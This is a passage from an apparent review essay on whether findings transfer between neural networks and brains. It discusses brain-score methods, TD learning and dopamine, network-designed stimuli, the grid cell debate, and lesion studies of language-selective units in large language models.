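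The match may also depend on the model's exposure to a language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) proposes testing whether a model trained mainly on Chinese matches Chinese speakers best and English speakers worst. As the title indicates, the paper attributes differences in the match across languages to the training data, not to the type of language.

Paris and Finn asked how much of a model's activity the match depends on. They used a regression with a bottleneck:

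$$\hat{Y} = X A_k B_k$$

Here $X$ is the model's activity, $A_k$ reduces its units to $k$ combinations, and $B_k$ predicts the brain recordings $\hat{Y}$ from those combinations alone. To find the combinations, they fitted an ordinary ridge regression, then kept the directions in the model's activity that contributed most to the predicted brain activity. They increased $k$ until the predictions nearly stopped improving.

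Between 1% and 3% of the model's dimensions were enough, which is 16 to 48 combinations for a layer of GPT2-xl. The directions in which the model's activity varied most were much less useful, and it typically took hundreds of them to do as well. L-PACT also compressed the models' activity by keeping the directions of greatest variation, which might have contributed to its poor predictions.

The useful directions generalized across participants. When Paris and Finn found them without using one participant's data and then fitted only the last step to that participant, a few dozen directions were still enough. The directions carried over less well between datasets. However, the number was also low for a GPT-2 with random weights, so it isn't a sign of anything the models learned. Noisy recordings may also reveal only the strongest few dimensions of brain activity. The result still matters for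 the claim of a shared mechanism, because two networks could agree on the small part of their activity that predicts the recordings and differ in almost everything else.

In a study presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues examined how the match changes as models gain ability. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, they compared 34 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The match peaked after 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, less than 3% of the way through, and then levelled off or declined. The match followed the models' grasp of the rules and patterns of language more closely than their ability to use language to get things done.

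Many things improve early in training, presumably including knowledge of common word meanings, so this timing doesn't show that grammar itself produces the match. The plateau doesn't necessarily weaken the comparison either. The brain's language network is separate from the systems it uses for reasoning, so better reasoning would not have to improve the match. For the same reason, a match with the language network doesn't support transferring findings about reasoning. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* quotes AlKhamissi as saying that models' similarity to the brain is "probably" still improving, but the plateau in his own data gives some reason for doubt.

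None of these studies used sentences chosen so that different mechanisms would predict different results. Fodor and colleagues used such sentences, and transformers failed to match the brain once the words were nearly constant. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) adds details that make this result more credible. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and their hybrid model used weights from earlier work, so they had not tuned it to these scans. A 2015 imaging study had also found that neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately track who acts and who is acted on, which fits the hybrid's separate list for each role.

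The study doesn't settle the question for today's models. None of the five transformers was a current chatbot, and one of them, SentBERT, condenses each sentence into a single list of numbers. A larger model might distinguish the roles in a layer that nobody has compared with the brain.

### The case for optimism

Brain recordings can sometimes distinguish between networks that behave alike. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), networks trained only by reward became highly accurate at their task but showed no significant match with human brain activity. Networks trained with both reward and a prediction objective did match. The recordings therefore gave a reason to prefer one kind of network over the other, which accuracy alone could not. But networks trained on another kind of feedback, with no prediction objective, also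 matched the brain, so the result doesn't show that the brain must learn by prediction.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained one version of a language model to match brain recordings less well, another to match them better, and a control to preserve its match. The first version did worse than the control on language tests, especially those of grammar and meaning, and the second did better. This suggests that the information behind the match is useful for language, but the model and the brain could still use that information through different mechanisms.

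Training towards random noise would be a helpful extra control for such experiments. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), researchers trained some Pythia models to arrange 627 sentences more like the brain does, and others towards noise with the same number of dimensions. If both kinds improved equally at grammar, the improvement couldn't be attributed to the brain data. A high similarity score also isn't enough to show a shared mechanism. If the researchers had kept 256 dimensions of the brain data, their measure would have returned 0.41 for two systems with no correspondence.

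Some neuroscientists expect much more from foundation models of the brain, which are networks trained directly on large amounts of brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the idea, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink have released or begun building such models this year. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too. Mineault is the more optimistic of the two.

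Optimism is reasonable if the aim is to find hypotheses, because researchers can run thousands of experiments on a network and then check the most interesting results with the few experiments that are possible in people. Nastase and colleagues likewise suggest using language models as "animal models" or "digital twins". This is worthwhile even if the network doesn't share the brain's mechanism, although the hypotheses will more often be right if it does.

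Better predictions of ordinary brain activity won't show that a foundation model shares the brain's mechanism, because the model could make the same predictions using a different one. Using virtual lesions to predict the effects of real ones, a goal from Mineault's blog, xcorr, is more demanding. If a foundation model correctly predicted how the brain responds to a kind of stimulation or damage absent from its training data, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism, because a network that works differently would be unlikely to get it right.

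## Which findings made in neural networks have held up in brains?

The best test of a network's predictive validity, in Geyer and Markou's broad sense, is a new experiment on brains that could contradict a conclusion drawn from the network. Research on dopamine and on stimuli designed with networks does fairly well on this test, but the best-known claim about grid cells does badly.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

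Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a rule for learning how much reward to expect, and researchers often use it to train neural networks. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave it its general form in 1988. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro used it to train TD-Gammon, a network that played backgammon at nearly the level of the best human players.

A program that learns this way stores a value $V(s)$ for each situation $s$, which estimates the reward still to come. After each step it calculates a reward prediction error:

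$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward from that step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program then adds a small fraction of $\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$.

Suppose a tone always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. At first every value is zero, so the juice produces an error of 1. After learning, the value is 1 from the tone until the juice. Nothing predicts the tone, so it now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

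Wolfram Schultz had found the same pattern in dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped if the juice didn't come when it was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague connected these recordings to the formula in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

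Most of the recordings came before the comparison, so they don't count as a successful prediction. But the formula has other consequences that researchers tested later. If a tone already predicts the juice, adding a light produces no error, so the animal should learn nothing about the light. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, found that monkeys learned little about such an added signal and that their dopamine neurons hardly responded to it. Steinberg and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, then created the missing error by activating rats' dopamine neurons at the time of an expected reward. The rats learned about a signal they would otherwise have mostly ignored. Adding a positive error to the program would have the same effect, so this result supports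 an intervention claim.

Older theories of conditioning also explain learning by prediction errors, so these two experiments don't favour TD learning in particular. TD learning more specifically implies that value spreads backwards one step at a time, because each $V(s_t)$ learns from $V(s_{t+1})$. During training, the error should therefore move gradually from the juice to the tone. Earlier studies had failed to find this shift in dopamine activity, but Amo and colleagues observed it in mice in 2022 (*A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error in machine learning*).

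The distributional version of the theory began with a finding about networks. In 2017 Bellemare, Dabney and Munos showed that networks played Atari games better if they learned the whole range of possible rewards and not just the average. One way to learn a range is to have many units that differ in how much weight they give positive errors (rewards larger than predicted) relative to negative ones. Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A unit that weights both kinds of error equally settles on a prediction of 5. A unit that weights positive errors three times as much settles on the prediction $V$ where $3(10 - V) = V$, which is 7.5. A unit with the reverse weights settles on 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a negative error in the unit at 7.5 and a positive error in the other two.

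Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this variety by reanalysing existing recordings from mice. They found that dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be to produce a burst rather than a dip, and that those that needed a larger reward also weighted positive errors more heavily. Lowet and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, ran new experiments. They found that neurons in the mouse striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, carried information about how variable a reward was, separately from its average. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted this information but left information about the average intact.

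Some researchers doubt that dopamine carries a prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong and colleagues propose that animals look back from a reward to find what caused it, and that dopamine signals these causal links. When mice received sugar water at random times, their dopamine response grew with repetition. A prediction error should have stayed level or shrunk as the mice came to expect rewards in that place. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington, Lindo and Dudman argue that dopamine sets how quickly mice learn from their actions instead of supplying the prediction error.

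Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defend TD learning in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original signal fell if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another signal came before them. Jeong's model could not explain this, whereas TD learning could if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way. Relying on that condition is also a weakness, because the TD formula doesn't specify how an animal divides its experience into situations, and a defender can often make it fit the data by choosing a different division.

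Even so, TD learning is the best example of a successful transfer from AI to the brain. There is strong evidence that many dopamine neurons carry something close to a prediction error, but whether the brain uses the TD algorithm itself remains open.

### Images and sentences designed to control brain activity

An encoding model can also help researchers choose new stimuli. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes a closed loop in which researchers fit a network to brain recordings, use it to create images that should produce a particular response, and then measure the real response.

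In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo designed images to strongly activate individual recording sites in the brains of three macaques. The sites were in V4, an area midway through the visual system. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, the initial set had 640 greyscale images of objects such as cars, faces and fruit, placed at random on natural backgrounds. For each site, they built a model from the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then adjusted the pixels of new images until the model predicted very high activity at that site. The finished images were abstract patterns unlike the initial ones.

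Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* reported that the synthetic images produced about 40% more activity than natural ones. In a harder test, the researchers tried to activate one site while keeping activity low at neighbouring sites, and largely succeeded at most sites.

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the responses across each person's language network and then across people to get one number per sentence. They fitted a ridge regression to predict these numbers from the activations in layer 22 of GPT2-xl. On sentences left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

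They then used the regression to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, and selected 250 that it predicted would produce very strong responses ("drive" sentences) and 250 that it predicted would produce very weak ones ("suppress" sentences). The drive sentences were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while the suppress sentences were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch." People whose data had not been used to fit the regression then read both kinds.

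| Test | New participants | Drive sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Suppress sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed together | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Kinds presented in separate blocks | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Sentences altered by the researchers' method instead of selected | 2 | 57% higher | No suppression |

The selected sentences shifted activity in the predicted direction in both designs, but the size of the effect varied too much for a single percentage to summarize it well. In the mixed design, the differences were 0.27 standard deviations up and 0.29 down, which is less dramatic than 85.7% and 97.5%. The altered sentences probably failed to suppress activity because many were more like lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the regression.

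Many of the simple explanations for high brain scores don't apply here. The sentences stood alone and had the same number of words, so neither word count nor position in a passage could explain the effect. Testing new people also prevented leakage between neighbouring moments of one recording. The drive and suppress sentences didn't account for all of the predictive accuracy. Tuckute and colleagues found that the correlation in the new participants was 0.30 on the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone, compared with 0.43 on all 1,500.

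*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* later extended this approach to people, reporting that selected or synthetic images can also change activity in their visual systems. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers used a network to find the image that should excite each neuron most, then to generate varied images that should excite it almost as much. As a control, they used images that were closer to the best one, pixel by pixel, but changed it in random directions. These control images produced only 55% as much activity. So the network had identified which changes mattered to the neurons, not just which images looked similar. The result is clearer on average than for single neurons, because the difference was statistically significant in only 36.8% of them, or 20.8% after correction for the number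 of tests.

### Why control is better evidence than prediction, but not proof

An encoding model can get a good score by being roughly right about typical sentences. Testing it on the sentences with the most extreme predicted responses is harder, because this selection also picks out the model's mistakes. Tuckute and colleagues kept 250 sentences for each group, about one in 7,200. If the regression had predicted strong responses to some sentences for reasons unrelated to the brain, those sentences would have been especially likely to be selected, and the measured responses to them would have been ordinary. A model that relies on accidental correlations should therefore do much worse on this test than on a random sample.

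The researchers also changed what people read and observed the effect. Because they did not change how people's brains processed the text, successful control is a demanding form of prediction claim. An intervention claim would require similar changes to parts of the network and parts of the brain.

Successful control also doesn't prove that the network and the brain share a mechanism, since a network can predict which sentences produce a strong response without working as the brain does. The regression in the language study worked well with GPT2-xl, which processes text only from left to right, and also with BERT-large, which processes it in both directions. If two such different designs can make similar predictions, successful control with one of them doesn't show that the brain shares its design.

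In the language study, Tuckute and colleagues found that two of the main influences on the brain's response were how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. A much simpler model based on these two properties might have chosen similar sentences. In both the monkey and the human experiment, the researchers used brain recordings to derive the formula that linked the network to the brain, so the network did not make the predictions alone.

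Researchers can learn more about mechanism by choosing stimuli on which competing explanations disagree, such as "the child bit the dog". *A generative framework to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) moves toward this by turning an encoding model's predictions into a short verbal explanation of what a brain region responds to, such as a particular topic, and testing that explanation with newly written stories. The explanation can fail this test even if the encoding model predicts well.

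Mechanism may not matter for some purposes. James DiCarlo, who led the monkey study, said of such models, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". That is true for controlling brain activity, but this usefulness does not justify applying other findings about the network to the brain.

### Grid cells

In 2005 neuroscientists reported that some cells near the rat's hippocampus, called grid cells, fire at many places in a room that form a regular hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, or module, have the same pattern shifted to different positions. An animal has several modules with different spacings. Grid cells probably help the animal keep track of its position by adding up its movements, which is called path integration.

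From 2018 onwards, several teams trained networks to do path integration and found grid-like units in them. Banino and colleagues wrote that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, networks with no information about rats developed the same solution as rats because the task required it, which would be excellent evidence of convergence.

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received the starting position and velocity of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to report where the animal was. The researchers varied the network's design, training method and other settings, concentrating on settings close to ones that had produced grid cells before. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit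 scored above a threshold.

Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had any grid-like units. Whether they did depended on the form in which the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates didn't develop grid cells. Other networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire around one location. These networks developed grid cells only when each place cell's activity was high at the centre and fell below its normal level in a ring around it, not when the activity simply faded with distance.

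A simplified version of this target shows why it produces a grid. Let the place cell's activity at distance $d$ from its centre be a narrow bump minus a wider one:

$$f(d) = \alpha_E e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

Any such curve is a sum of waves. Along a straight line, and apart from a constant, the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ is

$$\tilde{f}(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

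Without the wider bump ($\alpha_I = 0$), the strongest wave has a frequency of zero, so it never repeats. If the wider bump is twice as wide and half as high, the two terms cancel at zero frequency, and the strongest wave repeats about every $6.5\sigma_E$. A network that has to reproduce many such targets will favour this repeating wave, and combining waves in several directions gives a grid. The researchers' target therefore already contains a preferred spacing, which doubles if they double both widths. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing in trained networks also increased with the width of the target.

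Even with the special target, almost every network developed only one module. When the researchers made the simulated place cells more realistic, with varied sizes and several firing locations each, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells. They also found that a series of earlier papers described one mathematical form of the target while the code used another, and that the form described in the papers did not produce grids.

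### The reply from the original side

One of these earlier teams, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, state in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) that hexagonal grids require, in addition to the task, activity that can't be negative and place cells with the surrounding ring. Three different network designs produced hexagonal grids under these constraints. The researchers also tested the units' function rather than relying only on their appearance. Removing the most grid-like units from a trained network made it much worse at tracking position, but removing the least grid-like units had little effect.

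Sorscher and colleagues also replied to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that their theory already explained which networks would fail, that grids were robust to the width of the target, and that ordinary place cells could produce grids with the right settings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues describe and answer this reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023).

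The critics replied that the robustness test covered only widths from 11 to 13 cm. When they tried 8 to 20 cm, even with networks as large as those in the reply, grids often disappeared. The new code for ordinary place cells produced square grids, not hexagonal ones, and used a different network design that randomly switched off half of certain units during training. Switching off a smaller proportion removed the grids without harming navigation. The theory was also incomplete, since networks often failed to develop grids under conditions where it predicted them.

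In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the whole dispute. They don't consider sensitivity to settings fatal, because the brain could use the settings that work. They are more concerned that real place cells don't have the required ring. This seems the more serious problem, because a target that the brain doesn't appear to use can't explain why the brain has grid cells.

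Dorrell and Whittington's review does support part of the original idea. Networks that only have to encode position can develop hexagonal patterns, but the patterns in different units have different orientations. Adding path integration aligns the patterns, as in a real grid cell module. They conclude that grid cells are a good solution when an animal must encode position precisely and update it as it moves, with limited neurons and non-negative firing. With plenty of neurons, place cells are the better solution. Path integration is therefore one of several necessary ingredients, a much weaker claim than the early papers implied.

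Trained networks and brains also appear to use different mechanisms for path integration. In some trained networks, units that respond in parallel bands perform path integration, and the network can do it without its grid cells. This conflicts with the removal experiment by Sorscher and colleagues, possibly because the networks differ. In the brain, certain cells fire in a grid pattern and also respond to direction of movement, and they seem to shift activity from one grid cell to the next. Dorrell and Whittington report that no trained network has reproduced this arrangement.

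The networks had this problem despite their high scores for predicting brain recordings. Nayebi and colleagues had reported in 2021 that networks of this kind predicted recordings from mice nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Sorscher and colleagues found a similarly high score for their own model, but they also generated random firing patterns that shared only the averages and correlations of the real cells. These patterns predicted an animal's cells about as well as another animal's cells did. Because random patterns can match such a score, it is not evidence that a network has the brain's mechanism.

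### The networks that did predict something about grid cells

Networks that researchers wired by hand have a better record. In the 1990s, researchers proposed that an animal tracks which way it is facing with a ring of neurons. A bump of activity marks the current direction, and other cells move it around the ring when the animal turns. Researchers later found such a circuit in the fruit fly.

In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2008) modeled grid cells with a two-dimensional continuous attractor network and suggested experiments to test the model. The connections in such a network determine which cells can be active together, so two cells that fire together in one room should also fire together in another room or during sleep. Schaeffer and colleagues list several experiments that confirmed this prediction. Vollan and colleagues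 have since estimated the connections between real cells from the timing of their firing, and found the shifted pattern of connections that these models need to move activity across the network.

The researchers built these models to produce grids and never claimed that grid cells emerged in them unprompted. The evidence for the models comes from consequences of their wiring that nobody had yet observed. Fiete helped develop this rival account and was also one of the main critics of the trained networks, so she had a stake in the dispute. But the sweep of 11,000 networks doesn't depend on the rival account, and the critics released their code.

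### Networks as a test bed for neuroscience's own methods

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran early video games. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so a good method ought to reveal at least some of its workings. In a simulation, they switched off the chip's transistors one at a time while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were essential for only one game. Each transistor performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with any particular game, so a neuroscientist who concluded that she had found a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong. Other methods, such as relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the screen, also produced patterns that revealed little about how the chip worked.

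The comparison may be unfair to neuroscience. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, points out that engineers deliberately separate a computer's levels so that game designers don't have to think about transistors. Brains and neural networks have no such separation. Learning gradually adjusts their parts to improve the behaviour of the whole, which may relate individual parts more closely to the outside world. The post cites units in language models that researchers can interpret and use to steer the model's output.

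Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore proposes networks as a better test bed. A researcher applies a method to a trained network, draws a conclusion about how it works, and then tests that conclusion with an experiment that is often impossible in an animal. Unlike Jonas and Kording, Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing the answer beforehand, because a researcher who knows it may unintentionally steer the analysis towards it. Both kinds of test seem worthwhile, because errors are easier to detect when the answer is known, and a test with an unknown answer shows whether a method can discover something unexpected.

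Some neuroscience methods have already done badly when tested on neural networks. Neuroscientists have long treated a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus as important for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of networks in which such selectivity mattered much less than expected and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Another study found that the geometry of a network's activity, which representational similarity analysis measures, partly reflected design features unrelated to the network's function. The attempt to identify one vision network among 20 from simulated choices was a similar test.

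This use of networks requires only that the network meet the method's assumptions, not that it share a mechanism with the brain. If a method gives false results on a network that meets those assumptions, neuroscientists have reason to distrust it in brains as well. A method's success on a network is less informative, because brain data may have complications that the network lacks, such as noisy recordings and unmeasured neurons. So far the studies are mainly warnings about what a method can miss. Whether selective neurons are equally unimportant in brains is a separate question that requires experiments on brains.

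### What separates the successes from the failure

The researchers who trained networks to navigate already knew what grid cells looked like. If researchers can keep adjusting a network until the expected pattern appears, networks that work unlike the brain will show it almost as often as those that work like the brain, so the pattern is hardly any evidence of a shared mechanism. But researchers couldn't have adjusted their networks to fit the gradual shift in dopamine activity or the responses of new readers to new sentences, because those results didn't exist yet.

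The findings that held up also depended less on arbitrary choices. The backward movement of the prediction error follows from the TD formula under a wide range of settings. Stable relations between grid cells follow from the wiring of the hand-built models. By contrast, most networks that learned to navigate had no grid cells, so the task alone gave little reason to expect them in the brain.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that whether a finding transfers to brains also depends on its level of detail. Any system that finds ripe apples in photographs will need some representation of round red things, so it is reasonable to look for one in a brain. But a system can spread that representation over its individual units in many ways, and the task doesn't determine which one a brain uses. Claims about how single cells fire therefore need much more support than claims about what information a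 population of cells carries.

Before collecting any brain data, a researcher can partly check whether a finding from neural networks is likely to hold in brains. She can train many networks on the same task, vary everything the task doesn't determine, and count how many of the networks that learn the task show the finding. If only a few do, she needs independent evidence that the brain shares whatever distinguishes those networks from the rest.

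## Which findings about brains have held up in neural networks?

Researchers can usually test whether a finding about brains also holds in a neural network, because they can inspect the network, alter it and run it again. The extrapolator's circle is therefore much weaker when going from brains to networks. Researchers can treat the finding as a hypothesis without first deciding whether the brain is a suitable source.

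The check still depends on how she translates the experiment, because brain damage has no exact equivalent in a network. She can set a unit's activity to zero, to its average, or to its value for a different sentence, and these may have different effects. A positive result applies only to the networks she tested.

### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists' language localizer picks out the brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models the same kind of material: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords. For each unit they calculated

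$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the unit's average activity for sentences and nonwords, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. The formula favours consistent units. If a unit averages 0.6 for sentences and 0.5 for nonwords, $t$ is about 2.7 when both standard deviations are 0.4, and about 11 when they are 0.1. The units with the highest values are the language-selective ones. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

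The researchers then disabled the top 1% of units in ten models and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen units. The table shows scores averaged over the models.

| Test | Intact | Random units disabled | Language-selective units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym (grammar) | 81 | 78 | 34 |
| BLiMP (picking the acceptable sentence of two) | 83 | 81 | 59 |
| GLUE (broader understanding) | 56 | 54 | 41 |
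| Average | 73 | 71 | 45 |

Random guessing scores 50 on BLiMP, so the models lost most of their ability on it. Disabling only 0.125% lowered the overall average to 61, but the drop varied a good deal between models. GPT2-XL fell from 71 to 58, and the larger version of Llama 2 fell from 76 to 37.

Random units are a fairly weak control, because units that respond strongly to sentences may also be unusually active in general, and disabling them could then disrupt a model whatever their function. A stricter control would have used equally active units that don't respond selectively to sentences.

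Other evidence also links the units to language. They responded most strongly to sentences, as the brain's language areas do, and responded more strongly to language than to arithmetic or computer code. They also predicted brain recordings better than random units did, but mainly when the researchers used very few units. For recordings of people reading passages, the advantage was statistically significant with 0.06% of a model's units but not with 0.125% or more.

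### How far does the parallel with brain damage go?

In both people and language models, damage to the parts that respond more strongly to sentences than to nonwords impairs language. This supports an intervention claim, but it doesn't show that the damaged parts work in similar ways. In Jonas and Kording's simulated chip, some transistors were essential for one video game but did nothing specific to it.

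Brain damage that causes aphasia, a loss of language, can also spare other abilities. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning...*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two people with profound aphasia. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests, and had marked trouble working out who did what in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet when they had to infer the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, one solved 19 of 25 problems and the other 39 of 40. On puzzles made of geometric patterns, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

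In an article from his university, EPFL, AlKhamissi compared the models to stroke patients, who often have severe language problems "while everything else is intact". His team's paper is more careful, noting that a model without its language units can't understand any task presented in words, and these models received only words. Kean's patients could show that they still reasoned well because the tests used numbers and shapes. For a fairer test, AlKhamissi has suggested disabling the language units in a model that also accepts images and seeing whether it can still identify objects or do mathematics.

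A newer experiment found a separation even with problems in words. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, whereas AlKhamissi's team had used none above 13 billion. They also chose neurons by their effect on the answer. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For neuron $i$ they calculated

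$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are its activity on the two problems, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. If a neuron's activity differs by 2 between the problems, and each extra unit of activity raises the preference by 0.3, the neuron scores 0.6. A neuron that is busy but makes no difference to the answer scores zero.

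Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, replaced their activity with the values from the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Neurons disabled | Average drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Average drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
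| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing neurons' values with those from a nearly identical problem damages the network only mildly, but the researchers got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average values. In GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, they found only a broad division between language and everything else.

So large models, like the brain, seem to separate language from reasoning, which the 2024 experiment could not show. Disabling the models' language neurons did not reproduce profound aphasia, though. The models made grammatical errors but still understood the questions well enough to answer them, whereas Kean's patients had lost most of their comprehension.

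The finer divisions may also differ between brains and models. Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic and code because they expected all three to use the brain's multiple demand network, which becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. Sorting the tasks by shared neurons alone produced groups that closely matched theirs. But Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms did not produce more activity in that network and drew on other areas instead. If logic and arithmetic do share neurons in the models, the models differ from the brain in this respect. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner.

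### A method can fail where the finding holds

The contrast between sentences and nonwords worked on language models with hardly any changes, but similar contrasts for other abilities worked much less well. To locate social reasoning, neuroscientists compare stories about a person with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph. To locate the multiple demand network, they can compare hard sums with easy ones. AlKhamissi's team found suitable units for social reasoning in only four of ten models, and for mathematics in only three.

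*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the most responsive 1% of units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling random ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the least responsive units lowered scores the most. On tests of social reasoning, disabling units selected with sums lowered scores more than disabling units selected with stories about beliefs.

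Han's team later used a different method and found some specialised parts for social or mathematical reasoning in language models, although this paper alone might suggest there are none. The finding that separate parts of the brain support different kinds of thinking may therefore hold in models, even though one of the procedures for detecting it in people doesn't transfer. The social contrast used only ten stories of each type, which is enough to find the right areas in a person but may be too few to pick out 1% of a large model's units.

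The general approach can be quite fine-grained with suitable materials. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units most responsive to 67 patterns of English grammar in seven models, and found that these units support the models' performance.

### What happens when a model matches the brain less well?

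If the match with the brain reflects something a language model needs, removing it should harm the model. Merlin and Toneva tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model. The brain recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

They gave each model an extra component that learned to predict the brain scans from the model's activity, then trained the model to make this component fail. At the same time, they trained the model to keep predicting words so that it would still work as a language model. They trained each control model the same way, but with the scans in scrambled order.

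The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read more than 200 kinds of linguistic information from the models' activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is animate. A model won a comparison only if it did significantly better than its counterpart. Overall, the controls won significantly more often.

For GPT-2, the result just missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match. The differences within grammar, meaning and other areas were not significant when averaged over all models and recordings. The win counts also give little indication of how large the losses were.

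Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the training may have removed useful linguistic information that the brain also happens to respond to. For example, if a brain region responds more to sentences about people, preventing the extra component from predicting that region's activity requires removing information about whether a sentence is about people. A classifier that detects animate subjects will then do worse, but it would do just as badly if the training had used a list of animate nouns instead of brain data.

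The control doesn't rule this out. Scrambled scans have no stable relation to the text, so the model has almost nothing to remove. The control does show that the training procedure alone didn't cause the harm. A better control would remove a similar amount of information tied to something other than a brain, such as another network's activity. Scrambling also destroys the resemblance between neighbouring scans, so the first group of models may have lost information about position in the text that the controls kept. Shifting the whole recording in time, as Nastase recommended for a different study, would avoid this problem.

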